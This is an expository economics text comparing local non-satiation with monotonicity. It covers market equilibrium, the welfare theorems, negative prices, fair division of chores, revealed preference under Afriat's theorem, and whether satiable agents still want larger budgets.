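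A satiated person can still be rational. The Utah notes call a consumer rational if her preferences are complete and transitive, and list local unsaturation separately, among other common assumptions. Pettini likewise says that non-satiation looks more like a human trait than a requirement of rationality. The coffee drinker who buys her ideal bundle and keeps her remaining coins has maximised her utility, so Pettini is mistaken in also claiming that non-satiation is necessary to guarantee that a rational choice is a maximising one.

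Models that assume everyone spends their whole budget exclude a satiated agent, but other models allow for one. Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, if people have equal budgets and convex, continuous preferences, there are prices at which the items can be divided among them, even if some people are satiated.

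## What economic theory needs from each assumption

Economists use "more is better" mainly in proofs about markets, and most of those proofs need only local unsaturation. Economists need strict monotonicity for fewer results, which concern the signs of prices and the outcomes a society can reach by maximising a weighted sum of utilities.

### Spending the whole budget

If an agent's preferences are locally unsaturated, her best affordable bundle uses up her whole budget. Border proves this by contradiction. Suppose her best affordable bundle x* costs less than her wealth w. Small changes to x* change its cost only slightly, so she can also afford every bundle within some distance ε of x*. By local unsaturation, she prefers one of those bundles to x*, so x* is not her best affordable bundle.

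The argument works whether the improvement is an increase or a reduction. Suppose the first coffee drinker has nine coins and holds four spoons of sugar and two biscuits, which cost her eight. She can improve on this by spending her last coin on half a biscuit, or by giving up some sugar, which also saves money. Either improvement shows that this bundle is not her best. Her best bundle, one spoon and four biscuits, costs all nine coins.

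If each agent's wealth is the value of what she owns at the start, and she spends all of it, then at any prices the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they own. This is Walras's law. It implies that if supply equals demand in every market but one, it also does in the last, unless the price there is zero. The law can fail when an agent is satiated before she has spent all her wealth. The drinker with an ideal bundle spends only eight of her twenty coins, so the value of total demand falls twelve coins short.

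### The cheapest way to a given utility

Border also proves that the agent's chosen bundle, x*, is the cheapest way to reach the utility it gives her. Suppose some bundle x were at least as good as x* but cost less. Every bundle close enough to x would also cost less than x*, and local unsaturation implies that the agent would prefer one of them to x. By transitivity she would also prefer it to x*, and she could afford it, so she would not have chosen x*.

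Someone who is satiated may pay more than she needs to. Suppose a person has twenty coins, wants exactly three biscuits, and is equally happy with one spoon of sugar or two. She may buy three biscuits and two spoons of sugar for eight coins, although three biscuits and one spoon would cost seven.

The converse is that the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility is also the best use of that amount of money. This does not depend on local unsaturation. Border derives it from continuity and a convex consumption set, provided that the set contains a bundle that costs even less. To show why the cheaper bundle is needed, he describes an agent who must consume at least two units in total, perhaps to survive. Her utility is 2x₁ + x₂, and each good costs one coin. The bundle (1, 1) is a cheapest way to reach a utility of 3, because it costs two coins and no bundle in her consumption set costs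 less. But it is not the best use of two coins, because (2, 0) costs the same and gives her a utility of 4.

### The first welfare theorem

An allocation is a division of all the goods among the agents. It is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation such that each agent has her best affordable bundle and total demand equals total supply. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if preferences are locally unsaturated.

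To prove it, suppose that some other allocation of the same goods made one agent, Jo, better off and nobody worse off.

1. Jo's new bundle must cost more than her wealth. Otherwise she could have bought it, and she would have preferred it to the bundle she chose.
2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as that person's wealth. This step uses local unsaturation. If the new bundle cost less, the agent could have afforded something slightly better than it, and therefore better than her equilibrium bundle.
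3. Adding up these costs, the new allocation costs more in total than everyone's wealth combined.
4. But everyone's combined wealth is the value of all the goods in the economy, and the new allocation consists of those same goods. It cannot cost more than itself, so no such allocation exists.

The proof does not require that more of a good be better or that preferences be convex, but it does require the new allocation to distribute all available goods. If a planner could throw goods away while traders could not, she might improve on the equilibrium by discarding something that everyone dislikes. The comparison is fair only if the planner and the traders face the same rules on disposal.

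Without local unsaturation, the first step still holds for anyone who would be strictly better off. If everyone would be strictly better off, that step alone gives the contradiction. An equilibrium with satiated agents can therefore leave room to make some people better off without making anyone else worse off, but not to make everyone better off.

### How satiation wastes goods

Suppose that A owns two loaves of bread and is indifferent among all quantities from one loaf upwards, while B owns nothing and always wants more bread. At a price of one coin per loaf, A cannot do better than keeping both loaves, and B has no wealth and buys nothing. Demand equals supply, so this is an equilibrium, yet giving B one of the loaves would help B without harming A.

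The second step of the proof fails for A, because one loaf is as good for A as two but costs less. At any positive price B can buy nothing, so the market clears only if A keeps both loaves. If bread were free, B would want an unlimited amount, so a price of zero cannot be an equilibrium. Every equilibrium is therefore inefficient.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example in which both agents can buy. Each has one coin to spend, and there is one unit each of items a and b. The first agent's utility is 6a + 2b. The second agent's is −b, so she dislikes b and does not care about a. At prices of 3/2 for a and 1/2 for b, the first agent can buy a third of a and all of b, for a utility of 4. The second agent can spend her coin on the other two thirds of a, which give her no utility. If she gave them to the first agent, the first agent's utility would rise to 8.

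Bogomolnaia and colleagues rule out such cases by adding a condition to their definition of equilibrium: each agent must buy the cheapest bundle that gives her the utility she attains. The second agent then buys nothing, and the first buys everything at prices of 3/4 and 1/4. (They give both prices as 1/2, but at those prices the first agent would spend the whole coin on a.) With this condition, their proof of efficiency follows the same steps as before, because anyone who could get an equally good bundle for less would already have done so. Efficiency therefore requires only that nobody overpay for the utility she gets, which either local unsaturation or the added condition guarantees.

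Thrift works here because the agents receive fixed budgets, so prices can fall relative to those budgets until the first agent can afford everything. In the bread economy, A's wealth consists of bread, so it rises and falls with the price of bread. Even if A were thrifty and kept only one loaf, B would have no money to buy the other.

### What strict monotonicity adds

If even one agent has strictly monotone preferences, every equilibrium price must be positive. At a price of zero she would take more and more of the free good, and at a negative price she would also be paid for taking it. She would have no best affordable bundle in either case.

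Monotonicity guarantees only that no price is negative. If a good had a negative price, an agent could take large amounts of it, spend the proceeds on all the other goods, and so get more of everything without limit. A price can still be zero. For example, left shoes are free when there are more of them than right shoes and everyone cares only about pairs.

Local unsaturation allows negative prices too. It guarantees that at least one price differs from zero, because if everything were free, an agent could afford any bundle and none would be best.

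Strict monotonicity also matters in welfare economics, where a planner might choose an allocation by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the set of achievable utility combinations is closed and convex, every Pareto efficient outcome maximises some such sum with no negative weights. But an outcome that maximises such a sum may not be Pareto efficient, because if someone has a weight of zero, wasting goods that only that person wants does not lower the sum.

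*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an early version of *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), proves that the reverse does hold in an economy where people exchange goods, if their utility functions are concave and strictly monotone. Suppose that an outcome maximises the weighted sum but some alternative helps a person without harming anyone. The alternative cannot raise the sum, so everyone it helps must have a weight of zero. A person it helps must have some goods in the alternative, since she could not have gained by ending up with nothing. Giving her goods to someone with a positive weight would then raise the sum above its maximum, which is impossible. Strict monotonicity ensures that the new recipient values the goods, whatever they are.

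Their counterexample has two people and one unit of each of two goods. The first person's utility is x₁ and the second's is √x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities each receives. Both have locally unsaturated preferences, but the first person does not care about good 2. If the planner gives the second person a weight of zero, the weighted sum is highest when the first person gets all of good 1, whoever gets good 2. If the first person also gets good 2, the second person's utility is 0 instead of 1, and the first person is no better off.

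Giving everyone a positive weight excludes this wasteful outcome, but it also excludes an efficient one, in which the first person has all of good 1 and the second has all of good 2. Moving 0.0001 units of good 1 to the second person would lower the first person's utility by 0.0001 and raise the second's by 0.01. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the transfer shrinks, so for any positive weights, a small enough transfer raises the weighted sum. The efficient outcome therefore maximises the sum only if the second person's weight is zero, and that weight also permits the wasteful outcome. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. The planner first maximises the first person's utility alone, then breaks ties using positive weights for both.

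The first person's preferences are monotone as well as locally unsaturated, since more of both goods always makes that person better off. So a single neutral good can make the characterisation fail, even if neither good is ever a bad.

The same allocation is an exception to the second welfare theorem, which says that, under suitable conditions, any Pareto efficient allocation can be an equilibrium after some redistribution of wealth. No prices would make the second person content with exactly what she has. If good 2 had a positive price, she would sell a little of it to buy some good 1, and if it were free, she would want an unlimited amount.

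With continuous, convex and strictly monotone preferences, this exception disappears. If the economy has some of every good, somebody has positive wealth. She would demand an unlimited amount of any free good, so all prices must be positive. A consumer with no wealth, the case that Border's cheaper-bundle condition leaves out, can then afford only the empty bundle, so it is the best bundle she can afford.

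### Negative prices

A good that everyone has too much of can have a negative price if getting rid of it is costly. Suppose every tenant in a building has the preferences described earlier, with utility y − (x − 1)² for x units of heat and y units of everything else. The boiler supplies two units of heat to each flat. Tenants can pass heat to one another but cannot turn it off or let it out. Since they are all alike, the market clears only if each chooses to keep two units. At that quantity the marginal utility of heat is −2, so its price must be −2, meaning that a tenant who accepts one more unit of heat also receives two units of other things.

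If tenants can remove heat at a cost of half a unit of other things, nobody will pay a neighbour more than that to take it. The price rises to −0.5. Each tenant keeps 1.25 units, where the marginal utility of heat is −0.5, and removes the other 0.75. If opening a window costs nothing, the price is zero and each tenant keeps one unit. Free disposal therefore rules out negative prices even when preferences are not monotone. (At positive prices, Border shows, a locally unsaturated agent also buys exactly what some agent with monotone preferences would.)

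A good can be a bad for most people and still have a positive price. Bogomolnaia and colleagues work out the sign of an item's price when utility is additive, meaning that each unit of an item is always worth the same to a given person. If at least one person likes the item, its price is positive, since otherwise she would demand an unlimited amount. People who dislike it can decline to buy it. If everyone dislikes it, its price is negative, since otherwise nobody would take it. If nobody likes it but someone is indifferent to it, its price is zero.

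### Markets where some people have enough

Satiation can also prevent an equilibrium from existing. In the bread economy, suppose A now wants exactly one loaf and is worse off with two. Then no price balances the market. At any positive price, A keeps one loaf and tries to sell the other, but B has no money to buy it. At a price of zero or below, B wants an unlimited amount.

Aumann and Drèze (1986) explain in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* that, whatever the prices, some traders may reach their satiation points without spending their whole budgets. Because these traders leave wealth unspent, some goods have no buyer.

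The usual solution is to let other people spend it. If A and B each receive one coin on top of the value of what they own, A has three coins' worth of wealth and still buys only one loaf, and B uses his one coin to buy the other. Economists call this a dividend equilibrium, or an equilibrium with slack. *Indivisible goods and fiat money* defines it as an equilibrium in which some agents may spend more than the value of what they started with. Doubling the dividend in this example would only double the price of bread. But if a third person also wanted bread, the division of the second loaf between her and B would depend on their shares of the dividend. In an ordinary equilibrium such divisions depend on who owns what, but here somebody has to choose the dividends.

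We can also describe the extra coins as paper money that nobody values for itself. *Indivisible goods and fiat money* credits Kajii (1996) with proving that the two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose A and B each start with one banknote. B uses hers to buy a loaf from A, who ends up with one loaf and two banknotes. A accepts the note because A is satiated and has no better use for the wealth. If everyone were locally unsaturated, nobody would end up holding notes at a positive price, so the notes would be worthless.

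The idea grew out of work on rationing. Drèze and Müller (1980), in *Optimality properties of rationing schemes*, studied economies in which coupons have prices. When the law fixes the prices of goods, the prices of coupons adjust instead to balance supply and demand. Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, uses this case to show that satiation need not come from unusual tastes. At fixed prices, a person who has enough coupons for her favourite among the bundles she can afford gains nothing from more coupons. His other case is a lottery over indivisible objects, such as the school places discussed earlier.

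An equilibrium with slack is weaker than an ordinary one, and *Equilibrium theory with satiable and non-ordered preferences* objects that Mas-Colell gives no conditions under which an ordinary equilibrium exists. Allouch and Le Van give such conditions in *Walras and Dividends Equilibrium with Possibly Satiated Consumers*. They allow a consumer to be satiated at bundles she could obtain, as long as she also has satiation points beyond what the economy can supply. Dividends become relevant only when all her satiation points are bundles she could obtain.

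The two versions of the bread economy show the difference. When A is indifferent to bread beyond one loaf, three loaves would also satiate A, although only two exist. An ordinary equilibrium exists because A is willing to hold the surplus. That willingness also makes the equilibrium inefficient, since the surplus is of no use to A. When A wants exactly one loaf, the only satiation point is feasible, and equilibrium requires a dividend. The weaker condition therefore restores existence but not the first welfare theorem.

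### Dividing a mixture of goods and bads

In their work on dividing goods and bads, Bogomolnaia and colleagues assume that doubling a bundle doubles its utility, whether that utility is positive or negative. This rules out preferences like the first coffee drinker's, for whom sugar becomes a bad at a fixed quantity. They give everyone the same budget, and if it is negative, each person has to earn a fixed amount by accepting bads.

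Under these assumptions, a competitive division always exists. It is efficient, and nobody prefers another person's share to her own. Compared with receiving nothing, either everyone is at least as well off or everyone is worse off. If some division can make everyone who wants some of the items better off than with nothing, without harming the others, then the competitive division does so, and each person's utility is the same in every competitive division. If no division leaves everyone at least as well off as with nothing, the competitive division makes everyone worse off, and there may be several such divisions.

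One of the paper's numerical examples can be put in terms of housework. Cooking lowers Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 2, while cleaning lowers Ana's by 3 and Ben's by 1. Suppose that doing all the gardening would raise either person's utility by 4. In the competitive division, Ana cooks, Ben cleans, and they share the gardening equally, so each has a net gain of 1. If the gardening is worth only 2, both end up at zero. If it is a chore that lowers either person's utility by 1, there are four competitive divisions. The table gives the wages that support each one when Ana and Ben must each earn one coin.

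| Ana does | Ben does | Wages for cooking, cleaning, gardening | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cleaning, gardening | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Cooking, half the gardening | Cleaning, half the gardening | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cooking, gardening | Cleaning | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Cooking, gardening, a sixth of the cleaning | Five sixths of the cleaning | 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 | −2.5 | −0.83 |

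Ana's loss in the last division is two and a half times her loss in the first, and nothing in the definition of a competitive division favours one over another. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest product of losses, which here is the equal one, but they give no specific ethical argument for this choice. The number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially, and one of their examples, with six people and five bads, has 31.

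Changing the amount of a good also has different effects from changing the amount of a bad. With additive utilities, adding more of a good that everyone likes never makes anyone worse off under the competitive rule. But Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that removing some of a bad can make someone worse off under any rule that always selects a single, efficient outcome and leaves each person at least as well off as with an equal share of every item.

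The proof needs only two people and two chores. Suppose Ana loses 1 if she does all the cooking and 4 if she does all the cleaning, while Ben loses 4 from the cooking and 1 from the cleaning. Take any efficient rule under which nobody loses more than they would by doing half of all the work. If Ana cooks and Ben cleans, each loses 1, so an efficient rule must leave at least one of them losing no more than 1. Suppose that is Ana. Now let the amount of cooking fall to a ninth of what it was. Ben would lose 13/18 by doing half of the remaining work, so the rule cannot make him lose more than that, and he does at most 13/18 of the cleaning. Ana has to do at least the other 5/18, so she loses at least 10/9 and is worse off even though there is less work to do. If Ben was the one who lost no more than 1, the same argument works with less cleaning. Ana had been cooking in exchange for Ben's cleaning,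 and now she has less to offer him, so such a rule would give her a reason to create more cooking.

Chores still differ from goods when they are relabelled as exemptions. If three people must share one hour of a chore, there are two hours of exemption to hand out, but nobody can use more than one hour. Goods have no such cap, since one person could take the whole supply. But this contrast depends on additive utilities. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that for more general monotone preferences, no rule can combine the same properties even when everything is a good.

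Bads can also make outcomes unstable. With at least four people and two bads, no rule can always select a single outcome that is efficient, free of envy and changes only gradually as people's dislikes change. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, therefore recommend an egalitarian rule for chores. It picks the efficient division in which each person's burden is the same fraction of what it would be if she did all the work. This rule gives a single answer that changes gradually, though it may leave some people envious.

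The egalitarian rule does not extend to mixtures of goods and bads. It requires each person to be indifferent between their own share and some common bundle. Suppose that Ana gains 1 from item a and loses 2 from item b, while Ben loses 2 from a and gains 1 from b. The only efficient division gives each person the item they like, for a combined utility of 2. But any common bundle has a combined utility of zero or less, because each unit in it harms one person more than it helps the other.

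## Whether choices can reveal that a good has become a bad

At any positive price, the tenant buys less than one unit of heat, so nobody can learn from her purchases how she would feel about a third unit. This illustrates Border's result that, at positive prices, a locally unsaturated agent buys exactly what some agent with monotone preferences would.

### Building the monotone hull

The monotone agent is, in effect, the same person with free disposal. To find the monotone hull of her utility function, take any bundle and consider everything she could be left with after discarding some, all or none of it. The hull gives the original bundle the utility of the best of these:

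v(x) = max {u(z) : 0 ≤ z ≤ x}

The tenant's utility is y − (x − 1)², where x is heat and y is everything else. Discarding other things never helps her, and discarding heat helps only when she has more than one unit. Her hull is therefore y − (x − 1)² up to one unit of heat and y beyond that.

| Heat, other things | Utility | Best bundle after discarding | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 1.75 | (0.5, 2) | 1.75 |
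| (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | −2 | (1, 2) | 2 |

The same steps work when the ideal quantity of one good depends on another. The baker with six units of flour and five of water has a utility of 10. She would do best to throw away half a unit of flour, which would raise her utility to 10.25, so the hull at (6, 5) is 10.25.

The hull is monotone but not strictly monotone. More heat together with more of everything else is always an improvement. Beyond one unit, more heat alone is neutral under the hull, although it was a bad under the original preferences.

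### Why demand stays the same

Border assumes that all prices are positive and that the consumption set is the non-negative orthant, so discarding never takes the agent outside it. The agent's preferences must be locally unsaturated and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity is half of continuity: if a sequence of bundles, each at least as good as x, approaches some bundle, then that bundle is also at least as good as x. This guarantees that the agent always has a best bundle among those she can reach by discarding.

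Suppose first that A is the best affordable bundle under her original preferences. Any bundle she could get by discarding part of another affordable bundle is also affordable, so it is no better than A. A is therefore also best under the hull.

Now suppose that A is best under the hull. She can then reach a bundle Z that is best under her original preferences by discarding part or none of A. Local unsaturation implies that Z costs her whole budget. If Z left out any part of A, it would cost less than A, and so less than her budget, so Z must be A.

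Nobody pays for something she is going to throw away. With ten coins and both prices at one coin, the tenant could buy two units of heat and eight of other things, a bundle with a utility of 7 and a hull value of 8. She actually buys half a unit of heat and 9.5 units of other things, which gives 9.25 under both functions.

### What the result leaves out

Border calls the extra generality of local unsaturation over monotonicity "illusory". This is right if the aim is only to predict demand at positive prices, but the two preferences still rank bundles differently. If the landlord raised the heat from one unit to three, the tenant would lose four units of utility, while an agent whose utility function is the hull would lose none.

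The result also fails for satiated agents. The coffee drinker whose ideal is two spoons and three biscuits buys exactly that for eight coins, even if she has twenty. Under her hull, four spoons and eight biscuits, which cost all twenty coins, would be just as good.

We also cannot replace "monotone" with "strictly monotone" if preferences must be continuous. Suppose other things cost one coin per unit and heat costs p coins, and the tenant has just enough money for the bundle (2, 10). She instead buys 1 − p/2 units of heat and spends the rest on other things. As p falls towards zero, her purchase approaches (1, 10). Any continuous preference that produces these purchases must therefore rank (1, 10) at least as high as (2, 10), which strict monotonicity forbids.

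When the price of heat is zero, the tenant takes one unit and leaves the rest. Someone with strictly monotone preferences would keep taking more, so leaving free heat behind is evidence against strict monotonicity. But it isn't evidence that heat has become a bad, because someone whose preferences are given by the hull would be indifferent to more heat and might also stop at one unit.

Choices at a negative price would reveal whether the good has become a bad. At a price of −0.5, the tenant stops at 1.25 units, while someone with the hull would accept heat without limit. But an observer often can't see choices at negative prices. Bergstrom (2018) notes in *Free Disposal* that one consumer who finds a good harmless and still wants other things is enough to rule out negative prices for it.

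### Afriat's theorem

Border's result covers an agent's choices at every positive price and every budget. A real observer has only a finite list of purchases, which contains even less information. Suppose the lowest price of heat on the list is 0.2 coins, at which the tenant buys 0.9 units. We can change her utility function so that each unit of heat beyond 0.95 adds 0.1 to her utility. She now always wants more heat, but not enough to pay any listed price for the units beyond 0.95, so her purchases are the same.

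Afriat proved in 1967 that this is always possible. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out his theorem as follows. If a finite list of purchases fits any locally unsaturated preference, it also fits a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. (A function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is never below the same mixture of their utilities.)

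The test for whether a list fits is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If an agent buys A when B costs no more, she reveals that A is at least as good as B. If B costs less, local unsaturation implies that A is better. A list satisfies GARP if no cycle of these comparisons includes a strict one.

The test depends on local unsaturation or a similar assumption because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, an agent who is indifferent among all bundles could make any purchases at all.

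*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) gives an example with three purchases. In the table, the paper's first good is heat and its second is everything else.

| Prices of heat, other things | Bundle bought | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 2 | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2, 1 | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

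The first row implies that (4, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2) and better than (2, 1). The second implies that (2, 2) is better than (2, 1). The third row adds nothing, because the other two bundles were too expensive. There is no cycle, so the purchases satisfy GARP. If the buyer later chose (2, 2) at prices of 1 and 4, that would create a cycle, because (2, 2) would cost ten coins and (4, 1) only eight.

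To construct a utility function, Afriat gives each purchased bundle t a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which represents the value of an extra coin at the time of that purchase. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

Polisson and Renou give the three bundles utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with λ equal to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Each purchase then supplies one linear formula for the utility of any bundle, namely the right-hand side of the inequality, and the agent's utility is the lowest of the three:

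u(x, y) = min {(x + 2y)/8, (x + y − 3)/2, x + y/2 − 5/2}

Each formula increases with both goods, so their minimum does too. Every bundle she bought is a best affordable one under this function.

But the same purchases also fit a function in which heat becomes a bad. This function subtracts 2 from u for every unit of heat above four. An extra unit of heat adds at most 1 to u, so each unit beyond four lowers her utility. She still always prefers more of other things, so her preferences remain locally unsaturated. Her purchases remain optimal because the change lowers the utility only of bundles she did not buy.

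The list is therefore no evidence for either function. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, conclude that a finite data set cannot refute continuity, monotonicity or concavity. They also warn against reading much into the constructed utility function. If at every purchase the other purchased bundles were too expensive, Afriat's method can rank the purchased bundles in any order.

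With an infinite list, the fitted function may have to be less well behaved. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proves that any list that satisfies GARP, finite or infinite, fits a utility function that increases when every good increases. This property is monotonicity rather than strict monotonicity, although Reny calls such functions "strictly increasing".

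### Three units of heat that the tenant did not ask for

Border's and Afriat's results concern agents who choose how much of each good to buy. Suppose instead that the landlord supplies the tenant with three units of heat and she has ten units of other things. If she cannot get rid of any heat, her utility is 10 − (3 − 1)² = 6. If she can open a window, she keeps one unit and her utility is 10.

Now suppose she can remove heat for a fee per unit, paid in other things. She removes heat until the benefit of removing a little more, 2(x − 1) per unit, falls to the fee.

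| Fee per unit removed | Heat kept | Total fee | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Someone whose utility function is the hull would never pay to remove heat, and neither would someone who always wanted more. So when the fee is between zero and four, the tenant's payments reveal that heat is a bad to her. At higher fees she keeps all three units, as the other two would, even though she would be better off with less heat.

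If the tenant could sell heat, her choices would again fail to reveal her dislike of the surplus. At one coin per unit, with other things at the same price, she would sell two and a half units and keep half a unit. Someone whose preferences are the hull would do the same. The three units would then be worth three coins to each of them, and neither would have to keep the surplus.

### Goods that come together

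An agent may also have to accept a bad to get something she wants. Bergstrom begins with a scene from *Through the Looking-Glass* in which a shopkeeper offers Alice one egg for fivepence farthing or two for twopence, on condition that she eats whatever she buys. Alice buys one, in case the eggs aren't nice, and so pays threepence farthing more to avoid eating a second. With free disposal, she could have bought two and left one on the counter.

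In other cases the bad is a by-product. Horses supplied both transport and manure, and *Goods and Bads* describes how economic growth turned the manure from an economic good into a bad.

Suppose the tenant's other things are computers, each of which gives off one unit of heat, and she has no other heating and cannot open a window. With y computers her utility is y − (y − 1)², which is highest at y = 1.5. If computers cost one coin each and she has ten coins, she spends 1.5 and keeps the rest. She would still gladly take another computer if it gave off no heat, but an observer might conclude from her spending that she has enough of everything. Someone with the hull would spend all ten coins.

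In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) ran an experiment that used tied goods to look for bads. Subjects divided tokens worth money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In most rounds, giving the partner more meant keeping less, so a subject who disliked the partner's earnings would keep every token, as would a subject who was indifferent to those earnings.

In a further set of choices, 34 subjects received fixed divisions of tokens and chose what each token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In one division the subject had 10 tokens and the partner had 130. At 10 cents a token they would earn $1 and $13, and at 6 cents, $0.60 and $7.80. Anyone with monotone preferences over the two payoffs would choose 10 cents.

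Subjects' choices were consistent with monotonicity 88% of the time, but eight of the 34 subjects violated it. Most violations came in the two divisions that favoured the partner, which suggests that these subjects disliked earning less than someone else. The evidence is clearer for the four of the eight whose choices fit a convex preference. Andreoni and Miller found dislikes that the ordinary rounds could not have revealed.

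### Discards that land on somebody else

Disposal may be free to the agent only because the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the tenant's window opens into the flat of a neighbour who has the same tastes and already has one unit of heat. The tenant has three units and lets out two. Her own penalty for excess heat falls from 4 to 0, but the neighbour's rises from 0 to 4. If she let out only one unit, each of them would have a penalty of 1. Her behaviour is the same as if the heat had vanished, so an observer who watches only her will miss the harm to the neighbour.

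Household rubbish raises the same problem. According to *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, most residents pay nothing for each additional unit of rubbish collected, although each unit imposes resource and environmental costs. If collection and recycling were the only options, the best fee would equal those costs. But when people can also burn or dump rubbish, the best fee can be negative, meaning that the authorities pay households to hand it over. Charging for collection also makes households' choices harder to interpret, because a household that puts out fewer bags may have reduced its waste or may be dumping it.

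### What an observer can infer

An observer who assumes local unsaturation can infer from a purchase that the agent prefers her bundle to any cheaper one, but not that she would want more of every good in it or that she is indifferent to the goods she did not buy.

The usual way of preparing the data can make monotonicity look better supported than it is. Caradonna and Chambers (2025) explain in *Revealed Invariant Preference* that economists typically observe prices and purchases but not wealth, so they assume that the consumer spent her whole budget. In the method Caradonna and Chambers describe, an economist also records every larger bundle as revealed better than every smaller one. If the data then fit a strictly monotone preference, the fit is no evidence of strict monotonicity, because the economist assumed it from the start.

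Assuming that people spend everything can even hide satiation. Suppose the coffee drinker with an ideal bundle has twenty coins and spends eight. An observer who sees only her purchases will record a budget of eight coins. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because whenever she buys one bundle instead of a cheaper one, she strictly prefers it. By Afriat's theorem, they fit a utility function under which she always wants more. To tell that she is satiated, the observer would need to know that she left twelve coins unspent.

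Strict monotonicity makes a difference when people choose from short menus. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) note in *GARP for Kids* that under local unsaturation there is a better bundle nearby, but it need not be on the menu. Suppose a child picks (3, 2) over (2, 4), and later picks (2, 3) over (4, 2). Under strict monotonicity these choices contradict each other. The first implies that (3, 2) is better than (2, 3), because (2, 4) is better than (2, 3). The second implies the reverse, because (4, 2) is better than (3, 2). Under local unsaturation the choices are consistent, since the child may think that four units of the first good are too many.

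Surveys could ask what people would pay to avoid a product, but *A case for measuring negative willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2021) reports that most studies of food and drink preferences have measured only what people would pay to have one. A similar cluster at zero appears in the model of a monopolist's pricing in Gans's *The Specialness of Zero* (2022), where free disposal creates a large group of consumers whose utility from the product is exactly zero. Such a group can include both people who would hate having to use the product and people who would barely notice it.

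The best evidence that a good has become a bad is that someone pays to get rid of it, or gives up something she values to avoid receiving more. Even then, the observer has to decide what she dislikes. Someone who pays to have a spare sofa taken away may not mind the sofa itself and just want the space.

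## Whether such an agent still wants more resources

The tenant never wants more than one unit of heat, but she would never turn down a free coin. Heat is a good that she enjoys directly, while a coin is a resource that matters to her only for what it buys. An agent that can have too much of any good on its list may still never have too many coins.

### Why a larger budget always helps

The indirect utility of a budget is the highest utility an agent can reach by spending it at given prices. If all prices are positive and the agent's preferences are continuous and locally unsaturated, indirect utility rises with every increase in the budget.

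Such an agent prefers a larger budget to a smaller one. This follows from Border's result that she spends her whole budget. Let A be the best bundle she can afford with ten coins. If she has eleven, A leaves at least one coin unspent, so she can afford a better bundle close to A. The same argument works for any two budgets.

If we assume local unsaturation instead of strict monotonicity, we can therefore no longer claim that the agent wants more of every good, but we can still claim that it wants a larger budget.

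Nonsatiation alone does not guarantee this result. The earlier agent whose utility stays flat between one unit and two has no satiation point. But if each unit costs one coin, she gains nothing when her budget rises from one coin to two, though she gains from a third.

The argument also assumes that every nearby bundle is for sale at the same prices. The tenant whose computers give off heat stops wanting more coins once she has 1.5, because she can't buy a computer without its heat. An agent that buys much of the world's supply will push prices up, and once it owns everything, it can't buy anything more with a larger budget.

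### Three agents with growing budgets

Suppose every good costs one coin per unit. The tenant's utility is y − (x − 1)². If her budget w is at least half a coin, she buys half a unit of heat and spends the rest on other things, so her indirect utility is (w − 0.5) − 0.25 = w − 0.75. The baker's utility is x + y − (x − y)², so she splits her budget w equally between flour and water, and her indirect utility is w.

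A hermit wants exactly three candles and four loaves, and his utility from x candles and y loaves is −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)². Candles and loaves cost one coin each, so his ideal bundle costs seven coins. If he has w coins, where 1 ≤ w < 7, he divides the shortfall equally between candles and loaves, and his indirect utility is −(7 − w)²/2. With seven or more coins, his indirect utility is zero.

| Budget | Tenant | Baker | Hermit |
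|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −18 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 5 | −2 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 99.25 | 100 | 0 |

The tenant and the baker both want a larger budget, however much they already have. The baker has the same indirect utility as someone with the strictly monotone utility function x + y, so the possibility of spoiling the dough does not reduce the baker's desire for coins. Only the hermit stops wanting more, though he might like a few spare coins if he were unsure of getting his candles and loaves.

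### Wanting more without paying any price for it

Local unsaturation concerns only how an agent ranks bundles, so it does not determine what the agent would risk for a larger budget. For example, an agent whose indirect utility is 1 − e^(−w), where w is its budget, always prefers a larger budget. But its utility never reaches 1, so if it has ten coins, it can gain at most e^(−10), which is less than 0.00005, from any increase.

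Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, and someone offers it a gamble that brings either enormous wealth or ruin (a budget of zero). Enormous wealth has a utility just below 1 and ruin has a utility of 0, so the agent will refuse if the chance of ruin is e^(−w) or more.

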